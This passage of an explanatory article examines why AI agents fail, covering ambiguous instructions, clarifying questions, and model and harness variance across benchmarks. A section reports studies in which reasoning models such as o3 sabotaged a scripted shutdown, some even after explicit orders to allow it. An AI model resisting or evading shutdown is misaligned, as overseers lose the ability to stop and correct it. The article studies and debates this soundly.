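| Original plus "archive them, don't delete them" | 94 |
| Original plus the names of the files to archive | 98 |

The irrelevant sentence is as long as the clarification, so the gain from 70 to 94 isn't due to length alone. The list of files makes it clear what to do with them, but the agent also no longer has to work out which reports are old, so the result reflects both a clearer instruction and an easier task. The developer could also test the clarification by giving the agent the opposite instruction, to delete the reports. If the wording only determines which of two readings the agent follows, the agent should follow either one reliably.

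To tell whether rewording the instructions helped, the developer needs to rerun the original version as well as the new one. If an agent has an even chance of success on every task and the developer reruns 20 failed tasks with reworded instructions, about ten will succeed even if the rewording has no effect. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from 70% to 94%, the developer needs about 36 runs of each version. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% with the same reliability takes about 290 runs of each.

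New instructions that will apply to many tasks also need testing on held-out tasks, which the writer did not use when drafting the instructions. The writer has usually read the failed runs and may include facts that help only with the tasks in those runs.

### Instructions derived from past runs

David and colleagues at IBM use a method called Semantic Feature Analysis to work out what a prompt omitted. It starts from completed runs, each marked as a success or a failure, and groups the outputs of each node, a step in the agent's workflow with its own system prompt. A language model condenses the outputs into plain sentences and looks for features of meaning that might separate good runs from bad ones, such as the condition under which the agent refused a request. A decision tree then ranks these features by how well they predict success, and a language model turns the results into extra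 instructions for that node. The method never runs the agent to compare alternative prompts.

Their worked example is an access-control agent with an ambiguous instruction, "Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted", which could mean users who are both or users who are either. The test user, Trudy, is authorised but untrusted. In 98 valid runs of the same request, 58 answers followed the first reading and 37 were refusals. The runs showed both readings, but somebody still had to say which one was intended. The correct outcome was a refusal, so the new instructions told the agent to refuse if either condition held. Accuracy rose from 50% to between 86% and 99%, depending on the model.

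For the main evaluation, David and colleagues used IFBench (following precise instructions), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several documents), HoVer (finding evidence for claims) and the easiest level of GAIA. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives success rates on held-out tasks at three spending levels.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | Lowest budget | Middle budget | Highest budget |
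|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 44.1% | 53.6% | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| HotpotQA | 41.0% | 57.3% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| HoVer | 49.3% | 53.7% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| GAIA | 70.0% | 75.2% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The gain on GAIA at the lowest budget was 5.2 points, or 158 successes instead of 147 in 210 runs. Those runs covered only 42 tasks, with five attempts at each. At the middle budget, the method beat GEPA, which searches for better prompts by running the agent repeatedly, also by 5.2 points. David and colleagues attribute this lead to workarounds for tool problems, which GEPA's prompts lacked. Such workarounds are closer to hints than to clarifications, since an agent can know exactly what the user wants and still not know what to do when a web page fails to load.

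The evaluation didn't test a neutral addition of the same length. The closest comparison was a simple rewrite, where a language model read 20 failed and 10 successful runs and revised the prompt once. At the highest budget, this lowered the HotpotQA score to 21%, so new text doesn't automatically help.

It is also unclear how much the semantic features contributed on GAIA. In a separate test with another model, withholding only the decision tree's results lowered the score by 8.6 points, but withholding all the evidence from the features, including the tree's results, lowered it by just 0.5 points.

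### Whether the failures share one root

David and colleagues argue that the main kinds of failure all stem from a system prompt that did not specify the expected behaviour. They support this with a table of how often each pattern occurred in failed and successful runs.

| Pattern | Benchmark | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a required check | IFBench | 68% | 55% |
| Search query in the wrong form | HoVer | 13% | 15% |
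| Search query without the key name | HotpotQA | 47% | 67% |
| Losing a key name between steps | HotpotQA | 32% | 55% |
| Repeating earlier work | HoVer | 80% | 92% |
| Correct answer surrounded by explanation | HotpotQA | 45% | 0% |
| Refusing to answer when an answer exists | HotpotQA | 2% | 0% |
| No recovery from a tool error | GAIA | 61% | 30% |

The figures don't support the claim well. Poor search queries and lost names, two of the supposed main failures, were more common in successful runs. The output format has a much stronger link to failure, and here the prompt may have left out what the grader required. However, a grader that rejects a correct answer because of the text around it could equally count as a faulty test.

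The definition of ambiguity is also too broad. After any failure, someone can think of an instruction that would have prevented it and say the prompt omitted it. An agent that skips a check may have had a task with only one reasonable reading and carried it out badly. To show ambiguity, the researchers would need to find two reasonable readings and show that failed runs followed the wrong one, as in Trudy's case.

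On HotpotQA, the method gained 16 points even at the lowest budget, where it had only one run per training task and so no two runs of the same task to compare. That gain can't have come from differences between runs on identical inputs, which David and colleagues treat as the signal of ambiguity. Their experiments are good evidence that instructions derived from past runs can improve an agent, but they don't establish how many of the original failures were due to ambiguity.

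### Letting the agent ask

Another way to supply missing information is to let the agent ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o replace the descriptions of the 500 coding problems in SWE-Bench-Verified with summaries too vague to solve the problems from. Agents received the full description, the summary alone, or the summary and the chance to question a simulated user who had the full description.

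Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full description, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. These percentages are higher than the share of lost performance that each model regained. For example, an agent that scores 50% with the full description, 25% with the summary and 40% after asking has reached 80% of its full score but regained 15 of the 25 points it lost, or 60%.

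The questions could also produce hints, because the simulated user knew which files needed changing. An agent could have found these files by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained file names for 9% of the problems and solved 59.5% of those, compared with 37.9% of the rest. Even if the file names caused that whole difference, they would have added only about 2 points to its overall score of 39.6%. The simulated user also had comments from the original developers' discussion, whose effect is harder to separate.

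Real descriptions with missing information tended to contain more code, error messages and other technical details than the summaries, so performance may fall less in everyday use.

In *DRIFT-BENCH* (the name is unrelated to drift within a run), Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced four kinds of fault into instructions: they altered the user's goal, built in a false assumption, changed or removed specific details, or made the language ambiguous. They kept only tasks that at least two of three models could solve with the original instructions, so a later failure was unlikely to mean that the task was impossible.

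The table shows six models' average success rates on operating-system and database tasks. It leaves out GPT-5.2 because the paper gives two different sets of scores for that model without explanation. With the original instructions, the six models averaged 83%.

| Fault | Without questions | With questions | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered goal | 47% | 57% | 26% |
| False assumption | 49% | 58% | 28% |
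| Wrong or missing details | 40% | 59% | 45% |
| Ambiguous language | 45% | 60% | 40% |

The recovery also depended on how the simulated user behaved. Success averaged about 57% with users who avoided giving details and 67% or more with rational or spontaneous ones. Any estimate of how many failures clarification would prevent therefore depends on how helpful the users are assumed to be.

In tasks that used online services, the faults did less damage, and three of the seven models scored higher with ambiguous language than with the original instructions. Letting agents ask questions in these tasks made performance worse, by an average of 25 points for ambiguous language. Bao and colleagues found that some agents stopped formatting their tool calls correctly once they could ask questions. Others mistook technical errors for unclear instructions and gave up. If clarification doesn't help, the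 instructions may still have been ambiguous, because asking can itself cause failures.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Researchers have also disagreed about whether clearer instructions remove an ambiguity or override something the model is trying to do. The dispute began with *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), a paper from Palisade Research, which studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. The researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, apparently to finish the problems. When the instructions included "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

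Some readers objected that the models had conflicting instructions, because they couldn't both finish the task and allow the shutdown. The Palisade team therefore told the models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and in one version added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common but didn't disappear. With the first addition, codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs.

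Other wording changes had effects that ambiguity doesn't easily explain. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt increased resistance, although models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight. Telling the models that they would never run again also increased resistance. This could be a sign of self-preservation, but the threat was so unrealistic that the models may have treated it as fiction.

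Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
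| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the maths task | 100% |

The 7% counts only runs in which the model complied by immediately requesting the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Looking at a file or trying to submit its answers early counted as non-compliance, so the model didn't necessarily sabotage the other 93% of runs.

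The change from 7% to 84% shows that a direct instruction to comply made a large difference. The change from 84% to 100% is harder to interpret because Rajamanoharan and Nanda clarified both that shutdown took precedence over the maths and that the model should keep requesting problems. They added the second point because the model sometimes stopped acting altogether, misinterpreting this as the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the remaining failures were therefore misunderstandings of the procedure, but the experiment can't show how many.

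Compliance stayed at 100% when the model expected to be wiped and replaced, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive. The last row, where the model had already finished its task, is also evidence against one. But that row is equally consistent with a strong drive to complete tasks, since the model could shut down without leaving its task unfinished. Clarifying the instructions and removing the conflict each prevented all of the non-compliance, so their attributable fractions add up to 200%. The total can exceed 100% because an unclear priority and a drive to finish the task could both have been necessary for the same failures.

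A critic raised a similar objection in the discussion below the article: the model might understand that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal and resist for that reason, but still give way to a sufficiently explicit order. The order would have overridden the model's reasoning without showing that the earlier instructions were ambiguous. Someone replied that wanting to finish one particular task is enough to explain the results, without a general drive for self-preservation, so the two sides agreed on more than the article's title suggests.

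Another reader rewrote Palisade's instructions as a scoring rule. The model earned points for solving problems, but if a shutdown notice arrived, it earned points only for shutting down. Resistance fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and to 1 in 100 for codex-mini. The reader had refined the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3 was the fairest test. The rewrite also clarified how to submit answers and what counted as a task, so this is another case where a longer prompt worked but we can't tell which addition was responsible.

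Palisade's later tests included o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that removing ambiguity reduced resistance to shutdown but often didn't eliminate it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% with stricter instructions. In February 2026, Palisade published similar results for a model controlling a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the model's resistance in simulated trials but didn't end it.

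These results don't contradict Google DeepMind's reported 100% compliance, because the wording was different. In their own version of the test, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own. Both sets of prompts gave shutdown priority, so the remaining difference looks more like prompt sensitivity or the effect of explaining how to comply. Ambiguity probably explains much of the original behaviour, but not the resistance that continued when a model was told explicitly which instruction took priority. Ladish, Palisade's director, attributes the behaviour mainly to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a survival drive, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*.

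### When a missed ambiguity counts against the model

A wrong guess about an ambiguous instruction also counts as model weakness if the agent could have noticed the ambiguity and done something about it.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this by giving agents either the full description or the summary and letting them ask questions. They varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions and recorded whether the agents asked any in the first three turns.

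| Model | Encouragement | Asked when details were missing | Asked when the description was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 82% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 43% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Neutral | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Strong | 0% | 0% |

Strong encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 much better at asking when it needed to, so many of its missed questions under the neutral prompt weren't due to a lack of ability. Llama 3.1 70B asked almost every time under strong encouragement, whether or not anything was missing, so its questions aren't evidence that it noticed a gap. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts. That is much closer to model weakness, which by definition persists across reasonable wordings.

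It is sometimes reasonable, however, for an agent to guess instead of asking. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details correctly from its own knowledge, and a user may prefer a sensible guess to a series of questions. Asking matters much more when a wrong guess could do lasting damage. In DRIFT-BENCH, when instructions contained false assumptions or faulty details, agents took risky operating-system or database actions without asking for clarification in about 70% of cases.

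Some faults in instructions can't be noticed by reading them. If an edit changes "orders over $500" to "orders over $50", a careful human would have no reason to question the new figure, so it would be unfair to blame the model for following it. To check whether a fault is noticeable, a developer can give the same instructions to several people who don't know the intended answer. If most of them ask what the user meant, the agent should have asked too.

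## Varying wording, model, harness and run together

Clearer instructions might help one model a lot and another not at all, so a developer who tests them on a single model can't tell how widely the result applies. In a crossed design, every model receives every wording of every task several times. The developer can then compare different wordings on the same model, different models on the same wording, and repeated runs of the same combination. With two models, three wordings and 20 runs of each combination, this takes 120 runs per task.

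### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance, which earlier separated differences between tasks from differences between runs, extends to a crossed design. For one task, let pᵢⱼ be the success rate of model i with wording j, mᵢ the average for model i, wⱼ the average for wording j, and p̄ the overall average. If every combination has the same number of runs, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (mᵢ − p̄)² + average of (wⱼ − p̄)² + average of (pᵢⱼ − mᵢ − wⱼ + p̄)² + average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

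The four terms are the variances associated with the model, the wording, the interaction between model and wording, and repeated runs. The interaction is large when a wording helps some models more than others.

Here is an invented example with two models and two wordings.

| | Clear wording | Vague wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

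The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each model's average is 0.2 away from the overall average, so the model term is 0.2² = 0.04, or 16% of the total. The wording term is the same. The interaction is zero because the vague wording lowers both models' scores by the same 40 points. The remaining 0.17, or 68%, is variation between runs of the same combination.

Different wordings can give very different shares, as the second and third rows below show.

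| Success rates of model A | Success rates of model B | Model | Wording | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 16% | 16% | 0% | 68% |
| 0.72 and 0.68 | 0.32 and 0.28 | 16% | 0.2% | 0% | 84% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 16% | 0% | 16% | 68% |

In the second row, the wordings differ by 4 points instead of 40, and wording's share falls by a factor of a hundred because variance depends on squared differences. In the third row, wording has no share, although changing it moves each model's success rate by 40 points. The two rates move in opposite directions, so the effect appears only in the interaction.

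The researcher's choice of wordings and models therefore partly determines the result. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis for models that rate language learners' responses, calls the choice of admissible prompts "a substantive decision, not a technical one".

As before, a factor's share of the variance differs from the share of failures that fixing it would prevent. In the first row, giving both models the clear wording would lower the failure rate from 50% to 30%, preventing 40% of the failures, although wording accounts for only 16% of the variance. In the second row, the better wording would prevent 4% of the failures, although wording accounts for only 0.2% of the variance.

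The 68% for repeated runs is large partly because each result is a single success or failure. It does not mean that bad luck caused 68% of the failures. If the researcher analysed averages of ten runs instead, the variance from repeated runs would shrink from 0.17 to 0.017. Repeated runs would then account for 18% of the total variance, and model and wording for 41% each, even though the agents' behaviour had not changed.

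### Two studies of wording

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They gave each model the same ten prompts and collected 100 responses to each prompt. They counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
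|---|---|---|
| Wording | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Interaction | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Wording therefore explains more than a third of the variance in the same responses or almost none, depending on what the researchers measure. Some of the prompts asked for originality, for example by telling the model to avoid generic ideas, but none asked for more ideas. The originality score was also an average over all the ideas in a response, about 48, which smooths out some of the variation between runs.

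Four of the ten prompts changed only the basic prompt's phrasing, formatting or order, or added spelling mistakes. Their originality scores were about the same as the basic prompt's. Most of the 36.43% therefore comes from prompts that asked for something different, not from prompt sensitivity. The study also covers a single creative task without tools or right answers, so its percentages are weak evidence of why agents fail.

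In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions from standard benchmarks, adding typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, personas and paraphrases that left the right answer the same. They divided each model's variance in correctness between question difficulty and the changes in wording. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) and more than 25% for the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

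These figures are upper bounds because the researchers ran each version of a question only once. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the wording. Its answers to different versions will sometimes differ by chance, and the method will attribute all of the variance to wording. Collecting several answers to each version would separate the effect of wording from chance, as in the earlier comparison of rewording with resampling.

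Brittlebench also shows that models are sensitive to different changes. The most harmful kind of padding, such as added quotation marks or blank lines, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 21.6 points and GPT-5's by only 0.8. Typos and similar errors lowered the two models' scores by almost the same amount, 9.4 and 9.3 points. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, so a comparison of models using one wording may not hold for another.

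### What coding leaderboards can separate

Researchers have tested combinations of models and harnesses more often than combinations of models and wordings. The two kinds of study overlap, because changing the harness also changes the system prompt.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 submissions to the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, each with results on all 500 tasks. The method comes from educational testing and separates an agent's ability from the difficulty of the tasks:

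log-odds of success = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

The first three terms make up the agent's ability. The pair effect is the part of ability that the separate effects of model and scaffold don't explain. The shares below are fractions of the variance in ability, so they leave out differences in task difficulty.

| Submissions | Number | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
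|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed part | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The 38% for scaffolds is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company submits its own model in its own scaffold and neither appears anywhere else, a high score could be due to either one. The split between model and scaffold then depends mostly on the statistical method's assumptions.

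Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a subset of 35 submissions in which every model appears with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. The scaffolds' share fell to 14%, but its 95% interval, 2% to 39%, still includes the original figure.

The drop came mostly from the variance between models, which rose from 1.66 to 5.11, while the estimated variance between scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. The total variance doubled, so the smaller set covers a wider range of abilities. The evidence from Terminal-Bench 2.0 is stronger because more of its models appear in several scaffolds. Its interval for the scaffolds' share of the variance is 4% to 14%.

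The pair effect is small on average but can matter for a particular agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result among the crossed submissions, 53%, in EPAM's scaffold, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks there, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. The pair effect also includes differences between scaffold versions and luck in individual submissions. Two submissions with broken result files would have made it more than five times as large if Bulut hadn't removed them.

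Bulut doesn't treat any of these effects as causal, because teams choose which models and scaffolds to combine. For example, a team may have spent months tuning its scaffold for one model.

### Experiments that cross models and harnesses

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, avoided this problem by running every combination of five models and five harnesses themselves. They ran each combination three times on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient histories. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. Each score was an average over 23 to 32 tasks, which is one reason repeated runs account for so much less of the variance than the 68% in the invented example.

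The shares varied with the kind of task. In searches through patient histories, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40%. In data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, repeated runs accounted for 40%. The shares also depended on which models were included. With all five models, the patient-history scores varied more between models than between harnesses, but with only the three main models, they varied more between harnesses.

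The same dependence explains how two recent benchmarks could support opposite conclusions. In *DeltaScience* (2026), changing the harness raised one model's score by 11.0 points, about twice the gain from changing the model. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), each harness's average score was within 0.7 points of the overall average, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. One of the model changes in *DeltaScience* was between two sizes of the same model, so a small difference from that change isn't surprising.

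Any such difference must also be compared with how much outcomes vary when nothing is changed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same agent changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

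*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) ran four small models in five harnesses on 413 coding issues. Each harness solved some issues that no other harness solved with any model. This may reflect chance as well as different strengths, because Liu and Han found that such advantages often didn't repeat in a second run. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs. It was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7. When they compared two models instead, it was the same model both times in 10 of 15 cases.

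Some combinations have effects too large to explain this way. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. The table shows how many of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks two of the models solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
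| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could be chance, since each task counted only once. But the gap between the models shifts by 38 percentage points in GPT's favour from OpenHands to PI, about three times the standard error even if the runs are treated as unrelated. This is the most extreme contrast in the table, so a repeat would probably show a smaller shift.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found a similar reversal with four runs per task. On 45 coding tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 36% and MiniMax M3 scored 31% in the Codex harness, but in OpenCode DeepSeek scored 32% and MiniMax scored 63%.

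Interactions between model and harness can also disappear when researchers average over different kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues measured how often runs ended normally with a result that the grader could read, whether or not it was correct. For Kimi K2.7 in Codex, this rate was 17.6 points lower on the coding tasks than expected from the averages for the model and the harness. On a test of planning with long inputs, it was 14.4 points higher than expected. Averaged over six benchmarks, the difference was 0.1 points.

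Harnesses may matter less as models improve. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between harnesses running the same model was 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. But the best agents solved almost 80% of these tasks, which leaves less room for differences. Li and colleagues found large gaps for newer models on harder tasks, which suggests that the trend isn't general.

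### When the harness hides an error

Li and colleagues also compared transcripts of the same model on the same task in different harnesses. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In both PI and openJiuwen, it wrote a command for the image editor GIMP that left out the instruction to quit, so GIMP waited indefinitely for more input.

PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and the model hadn't set one. The command never returned, the model received no further information, and the run failed when the task's 40 minutes ran out. The openJiuwen harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out that the quit instruction was missing, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed. It was partly lucky that the file already existed.

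A labeller who saw only the PI transcript would see a faulty command followed by failure and could reasonably blame the model. The other run shows that the model could recover once the mistake was apparent. Either correcting the command or adding a time limit could have prevented the failure, so both changes pass the counterfactual test.

A missing time limit harms some models more than others. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands in PI, where it achieved its best Terminal-Bench score. The effect of the harness depends on the model here because only one of the two models has the habit of setting its own time limits.

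OpenHands has a different rule that can turn a small mistake into a failure, which is to end a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. The rule stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly left a required argument out of its editing call. On one task, Kimi had worked out a design but was stopped before it wrote any code. The same design passed in both PI and openJiuwen.

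Liu and Han found a similar problem with long answers. When Qwen3.8-27B reached the maximum response length, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. On the larger of their two sets of coding tasks, 34 of the model's OpenCode runs ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation that the limit caused failures, but the increase could still be chance (p = 0.076).

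Restricting how much text the model can keep in context can have a larger effect. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context. One harness kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second harness raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, reducing failures by a net 23%.

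A run that ends normally may still have failed because of the harness. Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.7 on office workflows lasting several simulated days. With Codex as the harness, every run ended normally, but the average score was 12 out of 100. With OpenCode, only 88% of runs ended normally, but the average score was 70.

### When to blame the model

Failures caused by model weakness should persist across runs, reasonable wordings and harnesses. A crossed design can test this if it includes a second model. The table below uses invented numbers to show successes in 20 runs of each combination.

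| Task | Model | Harness 1, wording 1 | Harness 1, wording 2 | Harness 2, wording 1 | Harness 2, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile two ledgers | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconcile two ledgers | B | 17 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Convert a video | A | 0 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Convert a video | B | 17 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Book a meeting room | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Book a meeting room | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

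A team that tested only model A with harness 1 and wording 1 would see no successes on any of the three tasks, but the full table supports a different explanation for each task's failures.

Model weakness best explains the failures on the ledgers. Model A failed all 80 runs, so the 95% upper limit on its average chance of success over the four combinations is 3.7%. Model B's results show that the task is possible, that the test accepts a correct answer and that both harnesses can work.

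On the video, model A can do the task but almost always fails in harness 1. Model B works in the same harness, so the problem is a poor fit between model A and harness 1, and the team could fix it by changing either one.

The meeting room task may be too hard for both models, or its test may be faulty. The team should have a person do the task from the same instructions and run the same test on the result.

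The team should also have human readers check the wordings, because if both wordings leave out the same fact about the ledgers, model B may do better only because it is better at guessing that fact. The harnesses should differ in ways that could affect the task, such as time limits and how they handle long histories. If neither harness has a time limit, comparing them won't reveal a command that never returns.

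Some of Li and colleagues' results resemble the pattern for the ledgers. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between 2 and 6 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in each of the four harnesses, while GPT-6 Astra solved at least 31 in each. This is good evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro is generally weaker on such tasks. But with one wording and one counted run per task, the results don't show which individual failures were due to weakness. Kimi K3's case is less clear, because it solved 7 tasks in two of the harnesses and 18 in another.

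Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 coding tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, although each needed a change of at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file every time. The researchers attribute 10 of the failures to poor judgement about the program's structure, because the agent treated a symptom or misjudged how much to change.

Each agent tried each task only once, but bad luck probably doesn't explain most of these failures. If all 19 agents had a 20% chance of solving a task, they would all fail it only 1.4% of the time. A fault in the tests is harder to rule out, since they might require behaviour the task description doesn't mention.

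If a newer model solved the tasks from the same descriptions and couldn't look up the answers, that would be evidence that the earlier models were too weak. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts.

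## Replaying a failed run and changing one step

A crossed experiment needs many runs, but a developer often starts with a single failed run and wants to know where it went wrong. To find out, the developer can restore the run to just before a suspicious step, change that step and let the agent continue. A run can have more than a hundred steps, so researchers have built tools that read the transcript and suggest which step to change.

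### Finding the step automatically

Researchers test many of these tools on Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 along with the rescue test. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were answering questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

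Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same steps in three ways. In the all-at-once method, it read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it labeled a mistake. In binary search, it picked which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The table averages the results over the two parts of the benchmark and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question.

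| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

When GPT-4o read the whole log, it named the right agent in more than half of the runs but found fewer of the marked steps than random guessing would have. Even the best method for finding those steps was barely better than chance.

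By late 2026, the best methods found the marked step in about half of the runs. Deng and colleagues' system, Defa, found 52.7% of the marked steps with GLM-5.2 as the judge, while the same model found only 17.9% when it read each log in one pass. Defa works out which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its source and forward to its effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. Defa and the annotators both chose step 16.

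AgentRx checks each run against a list of constraints and gives the confirmed violations to a judge model as evidence. Its developers tested it on a separate set of 115 failed runs. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, it found the marked step in 36% to 40% of the Who&When runs, depending on the judge.

A common mistake is to choose a step that comes too late, because error messages and failed retries often look worse than the error that led to them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores how unusual each step looks inside a language model, then passes part of a later step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on. This method found the marked step in 47.6% of the shorter Who&When runs and 34.5% of the longer ones, without being given the correct answer to the task.

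Scores are much higher when researchers plant the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each created by inserting an error into a successful run. In *RecordRoute* (2026), Duan, Li and colleagues' system found the planted step in 90.9% of Who&When Pro's text runs, but the marked step in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' benchmark. The system ranks steps by the words and word fragments they contain, without using a language model, so planted errors may leave traces in the wording that natural errors don't. The natural failures were also harder because they averaged 27 candidate steps instead of 6, and the system had far fewer of them to learn from.

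### What the models' activations contain

A model may contain more information about the failing step than its answer shows. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven small open-weight models using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations at each step and estimate whether that step is the marked one. On the shorter Who&When runs, the probe for Qwen 7B found the marked step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time.

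The researchers then searched the model's attention heads, which determine what earlier text it draws on, for ones that tended to focus on the marked step. They fed the step these heads focused on into the parts of the model that produce the answer, a technique they call grafting. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on the shorter runs.

The grafting result supports their conclusion that the models had useful information they didn't express. The gap between the probe and the answers is weaker evidence because the probe, which learned from labelled runs in the same benchmark, may have partly learned where annotators tend to put labels. The test sets were also small, with 63 shorter runs and 28 longer ones.

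### An annotated step isn't a proven cause

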